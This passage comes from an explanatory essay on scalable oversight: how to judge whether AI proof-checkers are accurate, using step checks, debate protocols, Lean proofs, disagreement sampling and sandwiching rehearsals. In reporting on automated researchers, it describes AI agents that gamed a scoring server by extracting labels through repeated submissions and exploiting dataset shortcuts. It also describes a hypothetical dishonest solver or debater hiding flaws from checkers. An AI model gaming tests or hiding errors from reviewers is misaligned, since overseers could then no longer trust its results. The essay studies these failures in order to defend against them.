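This limit covers only checkable steps and assumes that the checks catch every error. If they miss one error in five, the limit rises from 5 percent to about 6 percent. The limit also applies to individual steps, not whole solutions. At an error rate of 5 percent, a solution with 20 independent steps would be entirely correct only 36 percent of the time, so most solutions could contain an error even if the checks find none in a sample of 60 steps.

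### How reliable step-level checking is

Specialists are scarce, so models will have to check many of the steps. Weak models do this badly because they accept nearly everything. Judging by the scores Pandit and colleagues report, GPT-4.1 accepted 98 percent of the correct steps but caught only 14 percent of the wrong ones. GPT-5 averaged 86.5 percent over correct and incorrect steps. On a similar measure, it scored 89.7 percent at deciding whether a whole solution was correct but 70.6 percent at finding the first error, so it evidently rejected some solutions for the wrong reason. Both models are now more than a year old.

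Sun (2026) tries to make step-level checking stricter in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, using 21 research-level proofs, mostly from First Proof, with expert verdicts. A model that judged each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10 invalid ones. The two it missed presented unfamiliar false facts in a rigorous format, much like the solution with the non-existent lemma.

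Sun's alternative makes the model write out each step in more detail and separate what comes from the proof itself, what comes from outside, and what is trivial. Anything non-trivial from outside needs its own proof or a precise citation. The model may call a step flawed only if it can show the flaw, and a step it can neither complete nor refute stays open. A proof with steps that stay open eventually fails. This procedure rejected all ten invalid proofs but failed to verify three valid ones. In one of these, the model did not know that specialists assume by convention that a certain kind of group is linear.

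By the same calculation as for the 60 steps, ten catches out of ten are compatible with a miss rate of up to 26 percent. The institute could still use the design by sending solutions with open steps to a specialist and discarding only those shown to have a flaw.

Barkallah and colleagues have a model rewrite a proof as separate modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each module, assuming that the results that module relies on are correct. In one olympiad solution, an earlier result showed that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma took this to mean that all the set's nonzero elements have the same sign, which doesn't follow, since the set could contain 1 and −2. Putting the two statements side by side makes the mismatch obvious, though it is easy to miss in a long proof.

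On the 100 corrected papers, the method missed roughly 40 percent of the known errors after eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini. Barkallah and colleagues also tested it with the stronger GPT-5.5 on 16 First Proof solutions in which referees had found 24 errors. One run found 66 percent of them, compared with 54 percent for judging the whole proof, a difference of about three errors. More runs raised the step-level figure to 71 percent and barely changed the whole-proof figure. Having a model check each step works better than asking it for a single verdict, but a clean report is far from enough to establish that a proof is sound.

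Outside mathematics, researchers often split a long factual answer into short claims and check each one. The splitting can be accurate. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers compared 410 extracted claims with the 15 answers they came from. Only one claim misstated its source, although 13 made no sense without context. This comparison did not test whether the claims were true.

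*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring mistake in which a checker treats a statement with several parts as one claim and accepts it on evidence for only some of them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covered that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth. It also points out that an answer can mislead even if every claim in it is true, because readers infer more than it states. Arithmetic is easier to check. In one study the survey cites, a program checked financial claims against companies' filings and accepted none of 600 false ones, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92.

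### What 120 solutions show about the other 880

Suppose 120 of the institute's 1,000 solutions have a part that someone can check conclusively. The institute asks each judge whether that part is correct, then checks it. The easy-label judge is right on 114 of the parts (95 percent) and the label-free judge on 96 (80 percent). This test measures performance on research-level work directly, which none of the other signals does. The margins of error are about 4 and 7 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

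The 95 percent may still be weak evidence that a judge can detect false parts. If 114 of the 120 parts are true, a judge that accepts everything also scores 95 percent, and one with GPT-4.1's rates would score about 94. The institute should therefore count separately how many false parts each judge rejected, and note which false parts would have convinced a careful reader. Even a judge that rejected all six false parts could have a miss rate of up to 39 percent, because six is such a small sample.

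The results imply nothing about the other 880 solutions without a further assumption. Even if being right about the checked part always meant being right about the whole solution, the easy-label judge's accuracy on all 1,000 could be anywhere from 11.4 to 99.4 percent. The label-free judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 9.6 to 97.6 percent, so it could still be the more accurate of the two.

The institute chose the 120 because they were checkable, not at random, so it can't assume their results apply to the rest of the pile. They probably come disproportionately from fields such as number theory and combinatorics, where there is often something to compute. A persuasion judge would also do unusually well on them, because a careful reader can do the calculation too. If it were 95 percent accurate on the 120 and 60 percent accurate on the rest, it would be 64 percent accurate overall.

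Without paying experts to mark some of the 880, the institute can still look for signs that they are different from the rest. Given their scores, the judges must disagree on 18 to 30 of the 120 parts, or 15 to 25 percent. The institute could pick a comparable step in each of the other solutions and ask both judges about it. If they disagreed 40 percent of the time, at least one of them would almost certainly be less accurate on those steps. A rate similar to that on the 120 parts would be only weak evidence that the judges were just as accurate, since both could have become worse in the same way.

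### Who chooses the parts

The checkable parts of a solution may also be its easy parts. Routine steps are the easiest for people to verify, and the AI solutions in First Proof's second round spelled out those steps most carefully.

A claim that is easy to check can be very hard to get right. Nobody can find the prime factors of a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes, but a computer can multiply two proposed factors in a moment. Counterexamples to conjectures, and formulas that someone can test against a direct count, are often also hard to find and easy to check. If every solution passes the institute's checks, they have not separated sound solutions from unsound ones, and the institute needs harder checks.

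A model that selects which of its sub-claims get checked could make the problem worse by offering only those likely to be correct. Suppose one step in a 20-step solution is wrong and the model that wrote it can partly predict which. It can offer five other steps and pass every time. If the institute picks five steps at random, it finds the error 25 percent of the time.

The 5 percent limit is also valid only if the steps are chosen at random. To find more errors, the institute could have one judge pick the steps it rates least likely to be correct in solutions the other judge accepts. Finding no errors in those steps would be encouraging, but the calculation behind the 5 percent limit would not apply to them.

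Choosing which steps to check is not enough if the solver decides where they begin and end, because a single step such as "the result now follows easily" can contain the entire difficulty. Barkallah and colleagues acknowledge that someone could put a whole complex proof into one module, so they ask for short modules. Sun's procedure lets the checking model split any step that seems too coarse.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

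A harder problem arises when everyone has good reason to think an argument is wrong but nobody can find the faulty step. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It came up in work on debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and break it into smaller claims until a person can judge one of them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a very large number, such as one with 600 digits. A fast test can show that the number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can divide the possible factors into intervals and claim that each interval contains none. At least one of these claims is false, but identifying it would mean finding a factor.

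Spot checks don't help much here. Even if someone could search a single interval, a random sample of 60 out of 1,000 claims would miss the only false one 94 percent of the time, and the result would look the same as a sample from a sound argument with 1,000 steps.

Their reply, prover-estimator debate, removes the need to find the flaw. One system, the prover, divides a claim into sub-claims, and another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses one sub-claim to divide further and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. After several rounds, a person judges a claim that is small enough to check.

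Suppose one of 20 sub-claims is false and neither system can identify which. The estimator can give each a 5 percent chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 5 percentage points, and by 0.25 points if the same thing happens in the next round. The prover gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw, because it can't point to a serious error in the estimates.

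But the estimator can also undermine a correct argument by doubting each sub-claim a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest prover's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most of them do has a ρ of 4. A proof that needs all of its 20 steps has a ρ of 20. With ε = 0.02, its conclusion could fail up to 40 percent of the time, which gives the earlier lower limit of 60 percent.

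When an argument is unstable, the protocol tends to reject it. A dishonest prover still loses on average to an estimator with somewhat more computing power, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. But the protocol takes less work than checking the full argument when ρ is much smaller than the number of sub-claims. The method therefore seems better suited to conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence than to the institute's proofs, where one bad step invalidates the whole proof.

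The paper also illustrates how hard flaws are to spot. The main theorem in an early version was wrong because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities where it needed each sub-claim's overall probability. Three researchers found and fixed the error and became co-authors.

The first attempt to train models this way did not get far enough to test the idea. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long passages. For the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6. In a sample debate from a larger model, the sub-claims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support. They do not consider this a refutation of the idea, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. They attribute the failure more to the training method than to the size of the models, but with models this small it is hard to tell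 which mattered more.

### Machine-checked proof

A formal proof avoids most of these problems because the computer checks every step, so even a flaw that no person could find stops the proof from passing. On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the function that encodes the prime numbers. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), Alpöge worked with the AI model Claude and published no accompanying paper, so there was no written explanation that could have persuaded anyone.

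The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof a day later, after establishing four things:

1. The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reported the same result.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared them.
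4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Computers did nearly all of this, but people had to decide whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean. Although they had done so in advance for a famous conjecture, the institute would need a new statement for each of its problems, and a small slip could make one worthless. If a statement begins "for every even prime greater than 2", no such number exists, so any claim about such numbers is trivially true and Lean will correctly accept a proof of it. Still, a specialist can read a few lines of definitions far more carefully than a long proof. This leaves a smaller part of the work where persuasiveness can mislead people.

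A formal proof also verifies only the theorem it proves. In December 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean proof uses one such space to establish that the conjecture is false, but doesn't cover the accompanying papers' further claim that infinitely many exist. The lead paper reaches its result by a different route, and Morrison (2026) points out in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that this route has no Lean proof yet. If a judge accepted the lead paper, the Lean proof would show that the judge was right about the conjecture, but not that the judge was right about the paper's argument.

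The share of mathematics that computers can check is growing quickly. Barkallah and colleagues wrote in 2026 that formalizing research can take months or years of expert effort. That September, FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) reported that mathematicians and AI agents had formalized most of the proof of the original, three-dimensional conjecture in half a month, working mainly from a book of more than 500 pages. The institute's 120 checkable solutions could become several hundred. The unchecked solutions would then differ even more from the checked ones, because fields with good formal libraries would probably be formalized first.

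### What the checks are worth on each route

Sub-claims test whether what the easy-label judge learned from schoolwork carries over to research. But the checkable part of a research solution is often a calculation and so resembles the schoolwork, which may partly explain the judge's 95 percent score.

As in the school-level test, a high score is stronger evidence when it comes from the label-free judge. Its 80 percent suggests that it responds to something related to correctness, though a persuasion judge could score as high if most of the false parts looked wrong to a careful reader. The institute can also use research-level sub-claims, instead of school-level labels, to determine which end of a label-free probe's scale means "sound". It could use 20 of its 120 sub-claims for this and keep 100 for the test.

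Sub-claims used in training can no longer independently test whether the training worked, and the same is true of labels and consistency rules. A judge rewarded for matching the 120 results will match them whether it has learned to recognize soundness or only correct calculations. If the system that writes the solutions is rewarded, it can learn to get the checkable parts right and leave the errors elsewhere. Pandit and colleagues note that language models already reach correct final answers through incorrect reasoning, so rewarding only the answer does not ensure that the steps are sound.

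Training on 60 sub-claims and testing on the other 60 would give a fair estimate of how well the judge does on sub-claims of the same kind, but it would not show whether the judge had learned only to check calculations. As with consistency checks, the institute would do better to keep one whole kind of example out of training. For instance, it could train on calculations and test on solutions that someone later formalizes, so that the judge would have to mark arguments with nothing to calculate.

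## Checking disagreements, and rehearsing on tasks with known answers

Most of the institute's solutions have no part that anyone can check conclusively, but it may be able to afford thorough expert verdicts on a few dozen of them. If it wants to know which of the two judges is more accurate, it should choose solutions they disagree about. These solutions don't reveal mistakes that both judges make, so they can't show whether either judge is good enough to use.

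### Which judge is better

When two judges give the same yes-or-no verdict, they are both right or both wrong, so the solutions they agree on can't make one more accurate than the other. When their verdicts differ, exactly one of them is right. Suppose they disagree on a share d of the solutions, and judge 1 is right about a share q of those. The difference between their accuracies is then

a₁ − a₂ = dq − d(1 − q) = d(2q − 1).

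If the easy-label judge and the label-free judge disagree about 120 of the 1,000 solutions, d is 0.12. If the easy-label judge is right about 90 of those, q is 0.75, and the easy-label judge is more accurate by 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points. Before it gets any verdicts, the institute knows that the gap is at most 12 points, because q can't be greater than 1.

To estimate q, the institute could draw ten disagreements at random and have experts settle them, whatever the cost. Suppose the easy-label judge wins nine. If the judges were equally accurate, the chance of the easy-label judge winning nine or more would be 11/1,024, or about 1 percent, and the chance of either judge doing so would be about 2 percent. The institute can therefore be fairly sure which judge is better, but not by how much. The 95 percent interval for q runs from about 0.56 to almost 1, which puts the gap between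 the judges anywhere from 1 to 12 points.

Ten verdicts are enough for this only because they all concern disagreements. If experts marked solutions drawn from the whole set, they would have to mark about 83 to find ten disagreements. At two referee reports per solution, that is 166 reports instead of 20.

The experts also have to be right. Suppose one judge grades solutions on soundness and the other on persuasiveness. They will disagree about polished solutions with a hidden flaw and sound solutions that are badly written, and a hurried expert will tend to side with the second judge on both. The institute could then get a statistically convincing result in favor of the wrong judge. A counterexample, a formal proof or the discovery that a cited lemma does not exist is much safer evidence than another reader's opinion.

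### What the disagreements leave out

A 6-point gap is compatible with accuracies of 97 and 91 percent, but also with 60 and 54 percent, or even 9 and 3 percent. To find out which, the institute has to sample the 880 solutions that the judges agree on as well. Suppose experts settle 20 of these and find that both judges are wrong about five. If the easy-label judge won nine of the ten disagreements, the estimated accuracies are

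easy-label judge: 0.88 × 0.75 + 0.12 × 0.9 = 76.8 percent,

label-free judge: 0.88 × 0.75 + 0.12 × 0.1 = 67.2 percent.

Both figures are rough, since five errors in 20 are compatible with an error rate of 9 to 49 percent among the agreed solutions. Even if a sample of 20 contained no errors, the rate could be as high as about 14 percent. An institute committed to using one of the judges should spend its whole budget on disagreements. If it is still deciding whether to use either, it should spend most of the budget on the agreed solutions, because most of the possible errors are there.

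*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examined strong models that had learned from a weaker model and become confidently wrong in the weaker model's blind spots. How closely the two models' scores moved together only partly explained these failures, and the variance of the strong model's scores looked more promising as an early warning. The institute could therefore also ask experts to read some agreed solutions on which a judge's scores are unstable. It should keep these separate from the random 20, so that those 20 still represent the rest.

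### Building examples that separate two concepts

The institute can build examples on which soundness and a named rival give different answers, rather than wait for useful disagreements to turn up. It will know the right answers because of how it made the examples. When the rival is persuasiveness, two kinds of example are useful.

| | Convincing | Unconvincing |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Both concepts accept it | A correct published proof, rewritten clumsily |
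| Unsound | A published proof with a subtle flaw added | Both concepts reject it |

The institute needs both sound and flawed proofs, because a judge that rejected everything would score perfectly on the flawed ones. It should also make harmless edits to some of the sound proofs. Otherwise a judge could do well by noticing that a proof had been edited.

Such examples are hard to make from schoolwork, where a careful reader sees most mistakes, but they already exist in research mathematics. Barkallah and colleagues collected papers whose authors later disclosed errors, and these papers had at least convinced the people who wrote them. Where a corrected version exists, the institute also gets a sound proof that looks almost the same. It should prefer errors disclosed after the model's training data ends, since that data may otherwise include the correction.

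A handful of these examples can be worth more than any amount of agreement. Suppose a soundness judge would reject 70 percent of convincing but flawed proofs and a persuasion judge only 10 percent. If the institute's judge rejects four out of five, that result is

(0.7 / 0.1)⁴ × (0.3 / 0.9) ≈ 800

times as likely for a soundness judge, assuming that the results on the five proofs are independent. In the earlier example, agreement between the two routes left the odds of soundness against a shared rival at five to two. This result would raise them to about 2,000 to one. With less favorable figures of 50 and 20 percent, the ratio would still be about 24.

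The calculation compares soundness with only one rival. Canavan and colleagues could build tests around a professor's opinion or a political leaning because they already suspected that those features would be salient to models. A judge that favored proofs using fashionable techniques would pass every test in the table, and the institute would not think to test for that preference unless someone already suspected it.

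### Training classifiers to disagree

To look for rivals that nobody has named, researchers can train several classifiers that all fit the easy labels but give different answers on the hard set. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced a method for this, called DivDis, and illustrates it with labelled pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that recognizes animals and one that recognizes backgrounds both fit these labels perfectly, but one labelled picture of a cow in a desert is enough to choose between them.

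DivDis works as follows:

1. Train one neural network with several heads, which are separate final layers that each give their own answer. Every head must fit the labelled examples.
2. At the same time, penalize any dependence between the heads' answers on unlabelled examples from the new setting.
3. Rank the unlabelled examples by how much the heads' answers differ, and obtain labels for the top few.
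4. Keep the head that gets most of those right.

Steps 1 and 2 minimize

Σ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ R(fᵢ),

where L(fᵢ) measures how badly head i fits the labels, and I(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled examples. R(fᵢ) discourages a head from giving almost all the unlabelled examples the same answer, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights.

Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. If two heads each answer "cow" half the time, their mutual information is one bit when they always agree or always disagree, and zero when they agree on a random half of the pictures. Lee and colleagues chose this measure because a head could disagree with another on every picture by reversing the other's answers, while still relying on the same feature.

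The main test of DivDis used pictures of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. In training, the background always matched the bird. Each classifier's score was its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. Ordinary training reached 7.0 percent, and DivDis, with two heads and 16 extra labels, reached 82.4 percent. Training two networks independently and using labels to choose between them reached only 36.0 percent. Different random seeds did not produce classifiers that differed enough to include a good one, so if an institute trains ten judges with different seeds, their agreement may be weak evidence that they are right.

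The method needs few labels because it asks only about disagreements. With four labels from the new setting, DivDis did better than two other methods did with 128. Lee and colleagues also prove that

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

randomly chosen labels are enough to pick the best of N heads with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the difference in accuracy between the best head and the next best. For two heads, a 20-point difference and 95 percent certainty, that comes to about 220 labels. Suppose the two heads disagree on half the examples. By the earlier formula, the better head is then right about 70 percent of the disagreements, and a majority of 15 randomly chosen disagreements would identify it with the same certainty.

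The results are less impressive when the shortcut occurs naturally. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show a drain that doctors have already inserted, so a classifier can learn to look for the drain. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUROC only slightly, from 0.717 to 0.737.

A harder test combined four small pictures in each example: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph of an object. In training, any one of the four was enough to predict the label. With four heads, the best head for each type of picture reached 99.4 percent accuracy on the digits, 75.1 percent on the house numbers, 66.1 percent on the clothing and 53.4 percent on the photographs. Guessing would give 50 percent, and a classifier trained directly on the photographs reached 68.7 percent. The heads learned the easy features but almost entirely missed the hardest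 one, the photographs.

Soundness in research mathematics may well resemble the photographs. If no head learns it, the final step still picks the best of the heads available, and the fact that this head beat the others could be mistaken for success. The method can also separate two concepts only if they give different labels to some examples in the unlabelled set, so it could not distinguish soundness from persuasiveness if every convincing solution in the set happened to be sound.

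Still, the institute could learn something from failing to produce disagreement. If it trained two heads on the school-level labels, penalized them for giving dependent answers about research-level solutions, and they still gave the same verdicts, it would seem unlikely that another concept fits the labels. That would be better evidence than agreement between two judges that nobody had tried to make disagree, though the four-picture test shows that training can miss another concept even when one exists.

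### Rehearsing on a stand-in task

An institute that can't get trustworthy verdicts on research-level solutions can rehearse on a stand-in task whose answers it knows but withholds from both routes. It trains its judges as it would for the real task and collects the same indirect evidence. Before looking at the answers, it writes down which judge each kind of evidence favors.

This design comes from a proposal called sandwiching. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, suggested finding a task at which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group then tries to get results from the model that match the more capable group's judgment. For instance, people without medical training might try to get good health advice from a model, and doctors would assess the result. When a commenter insisted that no data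 from the experts should enter the training process, Cotra agreed and regretted not emphasizing it more.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes sandwiching as two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts work with the model until they are convinced it performs well. In the outer loop, experts grade the outcome, the researchers revise the technique and the non-experts start again. The aim is a technique reliable enough that people can complete the inner loop correctly on the first attempt without grading, because nobody will be there to grade the real task.

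In their own small experiment, people used a chat assistant to answer multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from professional and academic exams. The rest were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that made competent readers non-experts.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
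| People with the model, when their combined vote was most confident | 81% | 88% |

The last row is the most relevant to the institute. The participants' combined confidence on those questions was 99 percent, the highest the scale allowed, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. They also saw the correct answer after each question, which would not be possible on a real task. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this removed one of the main difficulties sandwiching is supposed to test, which is recognizing without answers when a method is reliable enough to use. The experiment had results from only four people per task, and it excluded one person from each group who had outperformed the model without help.

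The institute could take university-level solutions whose soundness experts or proof checkers have already established, and use its school-level labels as the easy set. As a stand-in for persuasiveness, it could ask good secondary-school students which of the university-level solutions convince them. Many unsound solutions would convince the students, so persuasiveness, the rival concept, would differ from soundness here, as it may on research-level work. The institute must not use the hidden answers to make any choices during the rehearsal.

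The institute could then see which signals would have picked the better judge. These results for eight stand-in tasks are invented.

| Signal | Times it favored the more accurate judge |
|---|---|
| Higher accuracy on held-out easy examples | 5 of 8 |
| Fewer contradictions | 4 of 8 |
| Higher accuracy on sub-claims | 7 of 8 |

A signal no better than a coin flip has a 9/256, or 3.5 percent, chance of being right at least seven times out of eight. With three such signals, the chance that at least one does this well is about 10 percent if they are independent, so even the sub-claims would need further testing.

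The table omits agreement because it is the same number for both judges, so it can't show which is more accurate. It could still predict how accurate both are. The institute could check whether its judges were more accurate on the stand-ins where they agreed more often, and how often their shared verdicts were wrong. If shared verdicts had repeatedly been accurate when agreement was 88 percent, the same figure on research-level solutions would be more reassuring than it is by itself.

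That step from stand-ins to the real task needs its own justification. Cotra considers the case where a model surpasses every human expert and there is no model trained on true answers to compare it with, and suggests that techniques that have worked in several domains, and for people at several levels of ability, would probably keep working when a model goes from slightly worse than the best people to slightly better. This is a reasonable argument for a small step, and many research-level proofs are probably only a small step beyond what experts can check. But it relies on the same assumption as the argument from easy examples to hard ones, that nothing important changes once experts can no longer check the answers.

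However, the model's training text contains solutions and expert discussion of most university-level problems, and may contain verdicts on the very solutions in the stand-in, whereas it contains nothing like this about a new proof. The institute should therefore use problems and solutions that appeared after the model's training data ends, even if that leaves fewer of them.

### An automated search on a stand-in

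*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) showed how much methods can improve on a stand-in task and how unevenly the improvement carries over. In this study at Anthropic, which develops Claude, AI agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. The weak model represents people supervising a system more capable than they are. Unlike easy labels, its labels cover the task itself but contain many mistakes. The study measured success by the performance gap recovered, which works like the share recovered in the study of easy training data. It is 0 if the strong model is no more accurate than its weak teacher and 1 if it is as accurate as it would be after training on true labels.

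The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. The main task was to choose the better of two chat replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, each starting from a different loosely described idea and sharing its findings with the others. They recovered 0.97 of the gap after five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000. The agents never received the true labels, but they could submit predictions to a server for scoring as often as they liked.

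One of the best methods, which recovered 0.93, relied partly on agreement between a label-free probe and the weak labels:

1. Train CCS probes on different layers of the strong model, keep the one that satisfies its consistency rule best, and point it in the direction that matches most of the weak labels.
2. Compare the probe's answer with the weak label on each example. If they agree, weight the example by the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, give it only a small fraction of the lower one.
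3. Train the strong model on examples drawn according to these weights.
4. Adjust the model so that its preferences are confident and stay the same when the two replies swap places.
5. Combine the answers of 16 models trained in this way.

Agreement helped filter out bad labels here, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use it. But the probe used the strong model and the labels came from the weak one, so their mistakes were probably less alike than those of two judges built on the same base model. The weighting was also one of several steps, so 0.93 does not measure what agreement contributed. And finding out that the method worked so well required true labels. The study describes five of the agents' methods in detail, and each had a plausible rationale, but their scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.93.

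Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) then applied two of the methods found on the chat task to mathematics and programming, where the strong model had to judge whether answers were correct. The researchers allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The better method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second recovered 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on programming. The second method depended heavily on the strong model's answers before any training, which were much less accurate for programs than for mathematics.

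A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system, produced a gain of 0.5 points, which was within the noise. (In Anthropic's summary, the method tested is the agents' most effective, but in the technical account it is one that had recovered 0.78.) The method corrects doubtful labels using the untrained model's own preferences between replies, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that a better way of asking the model would have helped.

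Both failures happened because the method relied on knowledge that the model showed on the stand-in task but lacked, or didn't show, on the next one. The institute's label-free route also depends on the base model's unaided knowledge. If that knowledge is good for university mathematics but poor for research mathematics, the route could perform best in every rehearsal and then fail on the real task.

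### Why repeated scoring weakens a rehearsal

A stand-in task is most informative the first time someone checks results against its known answers. After that, each score influences what people try next, so the best result partly reflects choices fitted to the test. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring had essentially turned their test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods.

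Part of the problem is luck. Suppose 150 methods are all 80 percent accurate, and the institute scores each on 1,000 examples with independent errors. The standard error of each score is about 1.3 points, and the highest of the 150 scores will on average be about 3.3 points, or 2.6 standard errors, too high. If 20 points separate the weak teacher from a strong model trained on true labels, the winner will appear to recover 0.17 more of the gap than it does. In an extreme case, one agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process.

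Scores can also reveal the answers. An agent can learn the label of one example by submitting its predictions twice, changing only that answer, and seeing which version scores higher. The agents did this for the examples they were least sure about. Capping submissions stopped such tricks only when the cap was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

Shortcuts concern the institute more, because people can select for them without cheating. On the mathematics task, the agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. On the programming task, they worked out which solutions came from the same AI system and which systems were usually right. None of the researchers had predicted this, although they had tried to remove such patterns from the data. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. But methods based on shortcuts in the mathematics and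 programming data also did well on the separate test sets, which contained competition problems and harder programs, so a test on harder examples of the same kind would not have exposed them.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, measured how badly a method can overfit to a single test. They had agents look for training methods that reduce failures such as deception or obeying instructions hidden in a document. When a team of agents received scores from only one benchmark for hidden instructions, its best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks that the team had not used, the figures were −11.9 and 2.0 percent. Three teams that each worked on one benchmark for harmful requests also made gains on their own benchmark and almost none, on average, on the others.

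Scoring on several benchmarks at once worked better. In the main experiments, agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve on one of them. The top method for each of the ten failures then beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never used. However, higher scores eventually stopped bringing better results in a separate audit. It rated deception at 7.5 for the untrained model, 5.4 for a method from the middle of the rankings and 5.7 for the winner, where lower is better. Chen, Wen and Kirchner audited only four methods for each of two failures, so they treat the pattern as a question for further work.

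The institute could likewise develop its methods on several stand-ins with different content and record how many versions it tried. It would need to hold back at least one whole task and score only a single, final version on it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used their further benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to examine more closely, so they count it as validation data for that choice. They rely on the audit as the test because they did not use it to select anything.

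Expert verdicts on the institute's own research-level solutions need even more protection, because they are the only verdicts on the real task. The institute should finalize both methods before it looks at these verdicts, and buy new ones if it later changes either method.
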